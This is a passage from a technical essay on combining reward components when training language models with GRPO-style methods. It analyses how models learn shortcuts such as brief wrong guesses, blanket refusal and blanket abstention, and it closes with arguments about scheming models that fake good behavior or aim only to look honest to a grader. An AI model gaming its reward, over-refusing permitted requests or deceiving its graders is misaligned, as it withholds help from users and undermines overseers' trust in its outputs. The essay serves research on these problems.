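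The division also explains part of this. In a group where every answer is right and one runs over the limit, the advantages are the same at any length weight. But the division can't explain everything, because Liu and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern with GDPO, which applies the weights after normalizing. This model could probably fit most of its solutions into 4,000 tokens without losing much accuracy, so even a small reward was enough to make it do so.

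### Normalizing each component separately

Standard GRPO adds up the components and then normalizes the total. The alternative is to normalize each component within the group and then add the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed this method with every weight set to 1. GDPO uses the same formula with adjustable weights, then normalizes the sums again over all answers in the batch. This second normalization keeps the advantages from growing as a designer adds components, and some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it.

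Normalizing each component separately prevents one from dominating merely because its scores vary more. For uncorrelated components, Ichihara and colleagues show that the correlation between a component and GRPO's advantage is the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Separate normalization makes both 0.71. It also cancels the original point values, so raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 4 points changes nothing. A designer who wants correctness to count for more has to raise its weight $w_k$.

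The advantages also differ in cases where GRPO's would be the same. In a group of two answers, the better one gets an advantage of 0.71 when the total rewards are 0 and 1, but 1.41 when they are 0 and 2, because in the second case it scores higher on both components.

Li and colleagues prove that when every answer in a group satisfies exactly one of two yes-or-no components, each answer's two normalized scores cancel, so GDPO gives it an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO has a further benefit when all totals in a group are equal, but their example is a group of this kind. Two answers satisfy only the first component and a third satisfies only the second, so each total is 1 and GRPO produces no update. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the normalized scores are 0.58 and −0.58 for each of the first two answers and −1.15 and 1.15 for the third, which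 sum to zero for each answer.

For the delay in learning a rare component, normalization helps less than one might hope. In the sigmoid model, dividing by the component's own standard deviation changes the learning rule to

$$\frac{dz_k}{dt} = w_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

With this division, $z$ rises 3.0 times as fast for a component at 10% as for one at 1%, down from 9.1 times without it. The rare component then needs 3.7 times the weight of the common one to reach 50% first, down from 8.1 times, so a weight of 4 would now be enough.

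That calculation assumes very large groups. Averaging over random groups of eight answers gives a ratio of 8.1, and groups of 16 give 6.9. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no successes, so there is no difference for normalization to amplify. With the group sizes that most projects use, normalization helps little with a component that the model almost never satisfies.

Normalization works better when the problem is a mismatch of scale. Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. One output was simple English with no Japanese. When each reward was normalized separately, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A judge model preferred the normalized version's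 output to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

A better reward would also have fixed much of this. After GRPO, 68.7% of the translations into Chinese weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after separate normalization. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with separate normalization. The judge's preference rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. In English-to-Japanese translation, rescaling the rewards once, with fixed means and standard deviations from an older dataset, also prevented the problem. The scale of the rewards seems to matter more there than normalizing within each group.

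The results for accuracy and length are more modest. After training on both with a length limit of 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 23.1% on the competition benchmark AIME with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO. It exceeded the limit in 10.8% of answers with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. Before this training, it had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were over the limit. GDPO made answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy on this benchmark. For Qwen3-4B, however, AIME accuracy fell from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO.

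Ban, Xie and colleagues extended the method to images in *Arena-T2I Hard* (June 2026). They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with a reward for following the prompt and PickScore, a score for how much people tend to like an image. Training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness to the prompt by 1.1%, and training on faithfulness alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both rewards, normalized separately, raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Faithfulness improved more than when the model trained on it alone, by 6.8%.

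Yet Li and colleagues' models still guessed with separate normalization, which can even make the problem worse. Suppose a group of eight contains six long correct solutions, one long wrong one and one short wrong guess.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Advantage under the plain sum | Advantage after separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct solutions | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| One failed solution | 0 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.11 |
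| One guess | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Under the plain sum, the guess gets the same push as each correct solution. After separate normalization, it gets more than four times as much because brevity is rare in this group. Normalization amplifies whatever is rare, which is useful if the rare behavior is the hard one and harmful if it is a shortcut. In Li and colleagues' simulation with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, guessing reached 99% after 7,186 updates with separate normalization and 10,235 with GRPO.

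Theorem 1 doesn't cover this method, and the outcome depends on how compatible the components are. At $\rho = 0.9$ with groups of eight, a policy that mostly solves the task drifts towards guessing only if $\eta$ is below 0.18. Liu and colleagues' models may have avoided collapse because many correct solutions fit within their limit of 4,000 tokens, whereas far fewer fit within the 200 tokens that Li and colleagues allowed. Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO, but it would probably have the same weakness, because with equal weights its extra step only multiplies all advantages in a batch by the same number.

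### Making the easy part conditional

All of these methods still give credit to a brief wrong answer. A conditioned reward removes it. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, an easy component pays only when a more important one scores at least $t$, a threshold that the designer sets:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = r_{\text{easy}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,r_{\text{hard}} \ge t\,]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. With correctness as the condition and 1 point for each component, the totals are:

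| Answer | Plain sum | Conditioned brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and brief | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Changing one cell reverses the result in the model of guessing and solving. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, guessing earns 1.10 points and solving earns 1.01 under the plain sum. Under the conditioned reward, guessing earns 0.20 and solving still earns 1.01.

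For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the condition also made the weight of the length reward matter. These are GRPO's averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Length weight | Plain: accuracy | Plain: over the limit | Conditioned: accuracy | Conditioned: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 70.4% | 17.1% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 70.6% | 20.2% |

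The untrained model was right 68.0% of the time and went over the limit 54.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues say that GRPO fails to turn the looser constraint into better accuracy, which is true at a weight of 1, but accuracy rose by about 2 points at lower weights. Combining the condition with GDPO gave a better trade-off, with 70.4% accuracy and 4.9% of answers over the limit at a weight of 1.

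The weight still matters because a conditioned length reward stops a model from earning points with wrong answers, but can still reward it for giving up some accuracy to be brief. A long solution that is right 90% of the time earns 0.9 points on average. A short one that is right 60% of the time earns $0.6(1+w)$, where $w$ is the weight of the length reward. At $w = 1$ the short solution earns 1.2, more than the long one, despite being less accurate. At $w = 0.25$ it earns only 0.75, so the long solution earns more.

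### Trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues call their version of a conditioned reward trust-anchored gating. The component that serves as the condition is the anchor. If the anchor is correctness and there is one other component, the reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. At $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a brief correct one 1. These are half the totals in the conditioned column above, so GRPO would compute exactly the same advantages from Liu and colleagues' rule. What Li and colleagues add is a guarantee, a comparison with other remedies and a procedure for choosing the anchor.

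The guarantee is the counterpart of Theorem 1. If the anchor is the primary component, GRPO's average update leads to solving from any starting point and for every positive $\lambda$, as long as solving sometimes succeeds where guessing fails. The proof makes the same simplifications as Theorem 1.

In the experiments, gating came close to the accuracy of training on correctness alone and kept some of the benefit of the second component. With the gated brevity reward, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the plain sum and 0.634 for correctness alone. Its answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than the 310 with correctness alone. In the programming task with a gated speed reward, the same model solved 59.5% of problems, about as many as with correctness alone (59.3%), and its programs took 434 milliseconds on average instead of 486.

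The condition has to apply only to the easy component. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding an answer only if it was both correct and brief, and the models collapsed into guessing. A long correct solution earns nothing under that rule. In the mathematical model, guessing and solving earn the same expected reward, because both produce correct and brief answers with probability $\eta$.

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each component for 300 steps. They measure how far each copy has moved from the original, using the KL divergence per token on the copy's own outputs, and choose the component whose copy moved least. The idea is that the original model very rarely uses a shortcut such as always answering with the same negative number, so learning one requires a large shift. For the two Qwen models, the copies trained on the second component moved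 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the procedure picked correctness every time.

The procedure would be less reliable for a format reward. In the mathematical model, the distance after a component has been fully learned is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of outputs that satisfy it at the start. If 60% of outputs already have the right tags and 10% have the right answer, the distances are 0.5 for format and 2.3 for correctness. The procedure would choose format as the anchor, and well-formatted wrong answers would still earn points. When designers already know that correctness matters more than tags, as they usually do, they can skip the procedure and its extra training runs.

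### What a condition costs

A gated reward gives almost no signal when hard successes are rare. If 1% of answers are correct, every answer scores 0 in 92% of groups of eight, and at 0.1% this happens in more than 99% of groups. A plain sum could still teach the format from those groups. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover how long training takes.

Rewarding format only when the answer is correct can stall learning if the scoring program can only read answers inside the right tags. If 5% of outputs have the tags and a fifth of those are right, only 1% of outputs earn anything. Rewarding the tags whether or not the answer is correct would let the model learn them first, from the full 5%.

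Some easy components don't need a condition, because every correct answer satisfies them. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs and added an unconditional point for code that runs without errors. A program that does nothing could earn this point, but the model didn't collapse into writing such programs. On the CodeContests benchmark, the share of programs with errors fell from 14.1% to 3.9% with GRPO, while the average share of tests passed rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. A program that passes all its tests also runs without errors, so it earns both rewards and an empty program has no advantage over it. An empty program did have an advantage in Li and colleagues' task, where no correct program could finish within 3 milliseconds.

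A reward can also have several layers of conditions. The faithfulness reward that Ban and colleagues used splits a prompt into yes-or-no questions, some of which depend on others. If the image has no dog, for example, a question about the color of the dog's collar counts as a no, so the image can't earn credit for a red collar on the wrong object. All of their faithfulness runs used these dependencies, so the gains reported above don't show how much the dependencies contributed.

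### Adding components later

A curriculum controls the order of learning by training on the hard component first and adding the rest later. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated robots. The reward had one part, $r_b$, for completing the task and another, $r_c$, for constraints such as avoiding large movements. The agent trained first on $r_b$ alone, then on $r_b + w_c r_c$.

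The switch happened automatically. These agents have one network that chooses actions and another that estimates their value. When the chosen actions had scored well enough on the value estimates for a set number of steps, the program added the constraints. It also stored both versions of the reward for every past action, so the agent could reuse its experience after the switch.

Agents that trained on the full reward from the start sometimes learned only to satisfy the constraints, for instance by hardly moving. With the curriculum, task performance stayed the same or improved in almost all environments, and the benefit grew with the weight of the constraints. The curriculum made less difference in environments that were easy or where the agent failed to learn the task. When Freitag and colleagues discarded the stored experience at the switch, the results hardly changed, but the network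 weights from the first phase were essential. The agent apparently benefited from already knowing how to do the task. MacGlashan and colleagues' walking robot improved for a similar reason when its penalty for falling started small and grew during training.

The automatic switch wouldn't work directly with GRPO, which has no value network. A project using GRPO could instead switch when the success rate on held-out problems stops rising.

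A curriculum changes the path of training but not the final reward. If guessing has the highest expected reward in the last phase, Theorem 1 still applies, and a model that has learned to solve problems should eventually go back to guessing. In Li and colleagues' simulation, solving started nine times as common as guessing, but guessing still overtook it. A curriculum helps when the wanted behavior does score highest but training gets stuck before reaching it. For example, if the brevity condition makes learning too slow, training on correctness and format first could raise the success rate before brevity is added.

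Adaptive weights make the adjustment continuous. Yuan and colleagues gave more weight to components that had recently improved. This method reached higher accuracy than fixed weights, with similar scores for format and length. It still adds up the components, so at any moment it can favor a shortcut for the same reason a fixed sum can.

### Constraints and strict priorities

A constrained method sets a required level for one component and maximizes another. For example, a designer might ask for the highest possible accuracy with an average length below 300 tokens. The usual implementation, the Lagrangian method, adds the constraint to the reward with a weight that rises while the model violates the constraint and falls once the model satisfies it. The designer therefore chooses a target instead of a weight, which is easier to interpret, though the model may be unable to reach the target.

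The constrained version that Li and colleagues tested collapsed in all four mathematics settings. At each step, such a method trains on a weighted sum, so GRPO's normalization would cancel the weight on hard prompts here too, which may explain the collapse. Because they tested only one adaptation of one published method, the result is weak evidence against constraints in general, and especially weak for algorithms that don't normalize this way.

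A lexicographic method, for which Li and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues (2022), ranks the components. It maximizes correctness first and considers brevity only among policies that are equally correct, or nearly so. In the example with long and short solutions, it would choose the solution that is right 90% of the time, however large the reward for brevity. This is the strictest protection for the hard component. However, the method has to establish which policies are equally correct, and with noisy estimates from a few hundred problems, a loss of 2 points is hard to tell from chance. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a lexicographic method.

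### Choosing a remedy

To choose how to write the reward, the designer can start by sampling about 16 answers from the untrained model for each of a few hundred training prompts, then measuring the initial success rate of each component and the share of prompts with no correct answer. The designer also needs the reward gaps, including any penalties for failure, and an estimate of the reward that the lowest-effort output would receive.

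Suppose a reward gives 1 point each for a correct answer, the right tags and a length below 300 tokens. A bare guess inside the tags that is right 5% of the time earns 2.05 points on average. A tagged solution that is longer than 300 tokens and right 60% of the time earns 1.6. The best policy under this reward is to guess, and no curriculum or amount of training will change that.

Giving the length point only for correct answers reduces the guess to 1.10 points and leaves the solution at 1.6. Weighting correctness above 1.8 would also put the solution ahead on average, but the weight would have to exceed 6.7 on problems that the model solves only 20% of the time, so the condition is safer. The tag point can stay unconditional, since a correct answer can always have tags and the scoring program needs them.

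If the wanted behavior already earns the most reward but is slow to appear, the initial success rates can guide the choice of fix. For a component that starts at 10% success, separate normalization or a larger weight may be enough. If most prompts have no correct answer among the 16, neither will help much, and the model needs demonstrations or easier problems that teach the same skill before a gated reward can work.

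The training log should include each component's success rate, the output length and the share of groups with at least one correct answer. A parallel run that rewards only correctness gives a baseline for the accuracy the same model could reach. The total reward may still look good when brevity keeps rising while correctness falls below that baseline. In that case, training should go back to a copy of the model saved before the decline.

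## What does this mean for rewards that combine usefulness with safety or honesty?

An assistant that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, and one that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Both habits are easy to learn because the same few words work for any prompt. They resemble the bare guesses in the brevity experiments, which reliably satisfied one component of the reward and mostly failed the other.

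### Refusing too much

Suppose a refusal always earns 1 point for being harmless, while a full answer earns 2 points if it is harmless and helpful, and 0 if it is harmful. Answering then has a higher expected reward only if the answer has a better than 50% chance of being harmless. If a harmful answer scores −4 instead, that chance has to exceed 83%, so a model would maximize its expected reward by refusing a request it could answer harmlessly 75% of the time. Some over-refusal, meaning refusal of requests the model should have answered, can therefore come from the reward itself, even if the optimizer has no preference for easy outputs.

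*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how human feedback can make a model overly cautious when raters lack precise instructions. The method, developed at OpenAI, adds a safety score to the score from a reward model that measures only helpfulness. A separate language model estimates how likely each of a set of yes-or-no statements about the response is to be true, such as whether it apologizes, refuses or judges the user. The safety score is a weighted sum of these estimates. A short apology with a refusal ranks highest for a harmful request, but refusing a harmless request ranks below helping. A model can therefore no longer satisfy the safety component on every prompt by always refusing.

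This method scored 97.1 on F1, here the harmonic mean of safety and usefulness. Training for helpfulness alone scored 95.8, and training with human safety feedback scored 91.7. Human safety feedback thus scored worse than no safety feedback, presumably because the extra refusals outweighed the gain in safety. The rules also depend on a capable grader. The smallest model Mu and colleagues tried judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

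Newer rewards also treat harmful and harmless prompts differently. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores each response for safety, utility and honesty. It puts safety first on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones it uses a minimum over the scores, so safety alone can't earn a high reward. For example, a needless refusal that scores 1 for safety, 1 for honesty and 0 for utility would average 0.67, but its minimum is 0. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses a language model judge that rewards refusals of malicious requests and penalizes refusals of harmless ones. It multiplies the judge's score by a format score of 0 or 1, so perfect formatting earns a refusal nothing if the judge gives it no credit.

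Taking the minimum of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores resembles the rule that rewarded Li and colleagues' models only for answers that were both correct and brief. That rule failed because long correct solutions got no reward. The minimum should work better on harmless prompts, if the scores are accurate, because a good answer can be safe, useful and honest at once, and a refusal is almost never useful.

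### When safety is learned before the competing part

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) reports a learning order that made over-refusal worse. Kim and Kumar wanted a model to consider the harmful interpretation of a request in its reasoning and still give a safe answer, hoping this would make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful reasoning (up to a score of 0.3) and a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness, partly to stop the model from refusing everything.

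When GRPO used one advantage for the whole output, the answers' safety levelled off early. The reasoning then kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar conclude that safe answers were much easier to learn than harmful reasoning. Starting rates may partly explain this, since four other open models they tested seldom reasoned harmfully, even about harmful requests.

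They then tried to even out the pace of learning by training only on outputs whose answers weren't yet fully safe. This made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of what they were rewarding, because safe answers usually followed safe reasoning. Computing separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, and applying each only to its own tokens, worked. The order of learning had exposed a problem with how the algorithm assigned credit, and slowing down the easy component didn't solve it.

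The final model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930 on the quadratic mean of safety and compliance. Training with both rewards on the whole output gave 0.910, and training without the reward for harmful reasoning gave 0.892. It is hard to tell from these scores how often each model over-refused, because a perfectly safe model that refused everything would still score 0.71, whereas its F1 would be 0. Any answer that isn't a refusal also counts as compliance, even if it is unhelpful.

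### Paying a model to admit ignorance

A reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to admit that it doesn't know. A common alternative pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns

$$m = q - \lambda(1-q)$$

on average, so it should answer when $q$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The threshold is 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 82% for $\lambda = 4.5$.

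Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models on the question-answering benchmark CRAG using GRPO with $\lambda = 1$. With retrieved documents to consult, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 24.0% of questions after training, up from 7.7%. When the reward treated abstentions like wrong answers, the rate fell to 0.2%.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three-valued reward to train on another benchmark, Natural Questions (NQ), and found much more abstention. The table combines results from both projects. Its second column gives the reward the untrained model would have earned per 100 questions.

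| Model and benchmark | Reward before training | Abstained, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with documents | 10.6 | 12.6% → 32.3% | 49.0% → 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | 5.3 | 7.7% → 24.0% | 48.8% → 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without documents | −4.4 | 15.4% → 45.0% | 40.1% → 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | −16.6 | 6.0% → 53.6% | 38.7% → 34.9% |
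| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents | −17.4 | 21.3% → 66.4% | 30.6% → 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | −21.5 | 32.5% → 83.0% | 23.0% → 11.9% |

Correct answers became more common in the two rows where the untrained model earned a positive reward and less common in the other four. Six rows from two projects can't establish a rule, especially since the two rows with a positive starting reward are also the two with documents. Even a model that maximized the reward would lose some correct answers, because it would abstain when it had a 40% chance of being right.

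The size of the reward for abstaining matters too. Wei and colleagues changed it for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

None of these runs produced a policy that always abstained, even when abstaining earned half as much as a correct answer. So although such rewards carry that risk, training with them doesn't always result in constant abstention.

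In one setting, with 64 questions per batch, Gao and colleagues did find that their model soon abstained on everything, which left no differences in reward to learn from. They attribute this to the many groups early in training that contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, GRPO gives every abstention a positive advantage, even if the model could have found the right answer with more attempts.

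Blanket abstention earns 0 points per 100 questions, while the trained models in the table earned 23.4 on NQ with Llama and 6.8 with Qwen. The collapsed run therefore settled on a behavior that earned less than one the same kind of model could learn, as the sacrifice claim requires. Qwen's 83% abstention rate is not an example of this. Gao and colleagues' own method cut the rate to 49.5% and more than doubled the correct answers, to 26.3%, but the resulting model would have earned only 2.1 points under the three-valued reward. Anyone who prefers that model is judging it by a different standard from that reward.

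Their method changes the reward for each group. If at least one of the sampled answers is correct, abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If none is correct, it gets the same reward as a correct one. *TIAR* (2026) makes the adjustment gradual by setting the reward for abstaining to $1-2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that were correct. The average reward for an attempt is $2\hat p - 1$, so abstaining has the higher reward exactly when $\hat p$ is below 50%. *TIAR* presents this as an alternative to a fixed threshold of 50%, but it keeps the same threshold and doubles the difference between the two rewards.

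### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

Accuracy figures can't show whether a model abstains on questions it knows. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested for this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first token of each response decided whether the model answered or refused, so they could measure the probability of answering. They trained the model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average.

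Che and colleagues then looked at 500 other questions the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

A shared parameter can explain this. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the model has a 90% chance of being right on a third of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering earns 0.8 points on average in the first group and −0.6 in the second, or −0.13 overall. If one parameter sets the tendency to answer for all questions, training lowers it, and the model stops answering even the questions it usually gets right. This collapse is much like the ray interference described earlier. Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't happen when each question has its own parameter.

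To check the cause, they removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong. The median probability of answering then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs.

The total reward doesn't reveal this failure. In the example, it rises from −0.13 to 0 as the model stops answering, so the training curve shows steady improvement. A KL penalty doesn't help much, because in the sigmoid model its pull towards the starting behavior weakens along with the reward's pull as answering becomes rare.

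A harsher penalty for errors may not even make the model more careful in the intended way. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, just as it cancelled the weight on brevity. Once answers are this rare, training acts as if $\lambda$ were 1, and the threshold moves to 50%. (The collapse itself doesn't depend on this, because Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

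The experiment used a training mixture chosen to meet the conditions for collapse, and it tested one family of models on short questions with a fixed point for refusing. It therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens with refusals in free text.

### Making the honest response the easy one

So far, the easy part of the reward has been a problem. But if policy optimization quickly learns whatever is common and reliably rewarded, a designer can also try to make the wanted behavior common and reward it reliably.

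Che and colleagues did this by removing the option to abstain during training. The model has to answer every question and also give its confidence $c$, a number from 0 to 1. Whoever deploys the model then sets a threshold and withholds answers with lower confidence. The reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any given accuracy, the model earns the most by reporting its true chance of being right. Because it always gives a confidence, this signal can't disappear in the way that the signal for a rare answer does.

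The weight $\alpha$ on correctness has to be above 1, or the model could raise its reward by becoming less accurate. If $\alpha$ were 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% would score 0.79 points on average, but one that is right only 10% of the time and reports 10% would score 0.91, because it can predict more reliably whether it will be right. With $\alpha = 2$, the averages are 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

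In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy. However, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, and Che and colleagues didn't test whether a model would learn to state its confidence honestly in words.

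OpenAI's work in late 2025 on training models to confess their own misbehavior relies on a related assumption, that admitting is easier than concealing. Whether this holds for a given reward depends on how well the confession is checked. Suppose a true admission earns 1 point, and a denial earns 1 point unless a judge finds it false. If the judge catches every false denial, the reward gap between admitting and concealing is 1. If it catches only a tenth of them, the gap is 0.1, and learning takes ten times as long in the sigmoid model. With this weaker judge, concealing earns more reward on average if admitting also lowers the task reward by 0.2 points.

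Such a reward also needs protection against its own blanket strategy. If the judge rewards every confession without checking it, a model can get full marks by confessing to something after every task. The measurements recommended earlier would apply here too. Before training, a designer could count how often the model admits to known misbehavior, how often it confesses to something it didn't do, and how often the judge notices either.

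### Do early-learned stand-ins for a goal persist?

Some researchers worry that models may also acquire simpler goals first. Early in training, a simple stand-in for the intended goal, such as pleasing the grader, might earn nearly as much reward as the goal itself. If the model came to pursue the stand-in first, later training might never replace it. This argument relies on path dependence, the idea that the final model depends on the path training took.

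A separate argument from simplicity concerns the final model and can ignore the path training took to reach it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines this argument for models that would fake good behavior during training to gain power later. A simpler algorithm leaves more of the network's parameters free for other uses, which could raise the reward. Since many goals could motivate scheming, training might find a very simple one. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whose version of the argument Carlsmith discusses, measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to describe what the network does. Carlsmith mostly counts the parameters that the network uses.

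Carlsmith doubts that a simpler goal has a large advantage. A capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward, whatever its goal, so a simpler goal can only reduce the information needed to specify which concept to pursue. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits can specify any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save about 50 parameters at most, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion. He also notes that a strong preference for simplicity, with no influence from the route training takes, would predict strange results. A model trained to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He is skeptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the route.

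The reply to the path-dependence argument is that later training can overwrite what the model learned first. The tree-cutting agent eventually stopped cutting down its last trees. Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused almost everything for about 6,000 steps, but its median probability of answering later returned to 1.0. If the run had stopped at step 5,000, the refusals would have looked permanent. The smaller model was still refusing when its runs ended at 8,000 steps.

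In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, the effects of early training did persist. They trained Llama in two stages, and the second stage always rewarded abstaining when none of the sampled answers to a question was correct. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward and the final abstention rate was 0%. When half of the first-stage questions used the second stage's reward, the final rate was 40.6%.

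Training therefore replaces an early habit only if an alternative earns more reward and the model still sometimes produces it. The first condition may not hold when the early habit is a stand-in for the intended goal. For example, a model that aims to be honest and one that aims to look honest to the grader give the same answers as long as the grader catches every lie. Both earn the same reward, so more of the same training gives no reason to switch from one aim to the other. If the grader misses some lies, aiming to look honest may even earn more.

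The format experiments can't settle this dispute, because they measured which tags a model wrote, and the same tags are compatible with many goals. When the formats were nested, leaving out the think block always lowered the reward, unlike following a stand-in that loses no reward during training. The exclusive formats with equal rewards are closer to that case, but the models almost never used two of the three. Hubinger and Carlsmith are also concerned with the simplicity of the algorithm inside the network, not the simplicity of the output's format.

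The format experiments still suggest that a rarely satisfied component may receive almost no training while the total reward rises. To study which goal a model has learned, researchers would need tests in which the stand-in and the intended goal lead to different outputs. For honesty, they could save copies of a model throughout training and ask each copy questions that the grader is known to misjudge. If early copies give the wrong answer that the grader accepts and later copies give the true one, training has overwritten at least that behavior. If every copy gives the wrong answer, researchers could add correctly graded examples of such questions and train again, once from an early copy and once from the last. If the habit is harder to remove from the last copy, that would be evidence that it becomes entrenched as training continues.
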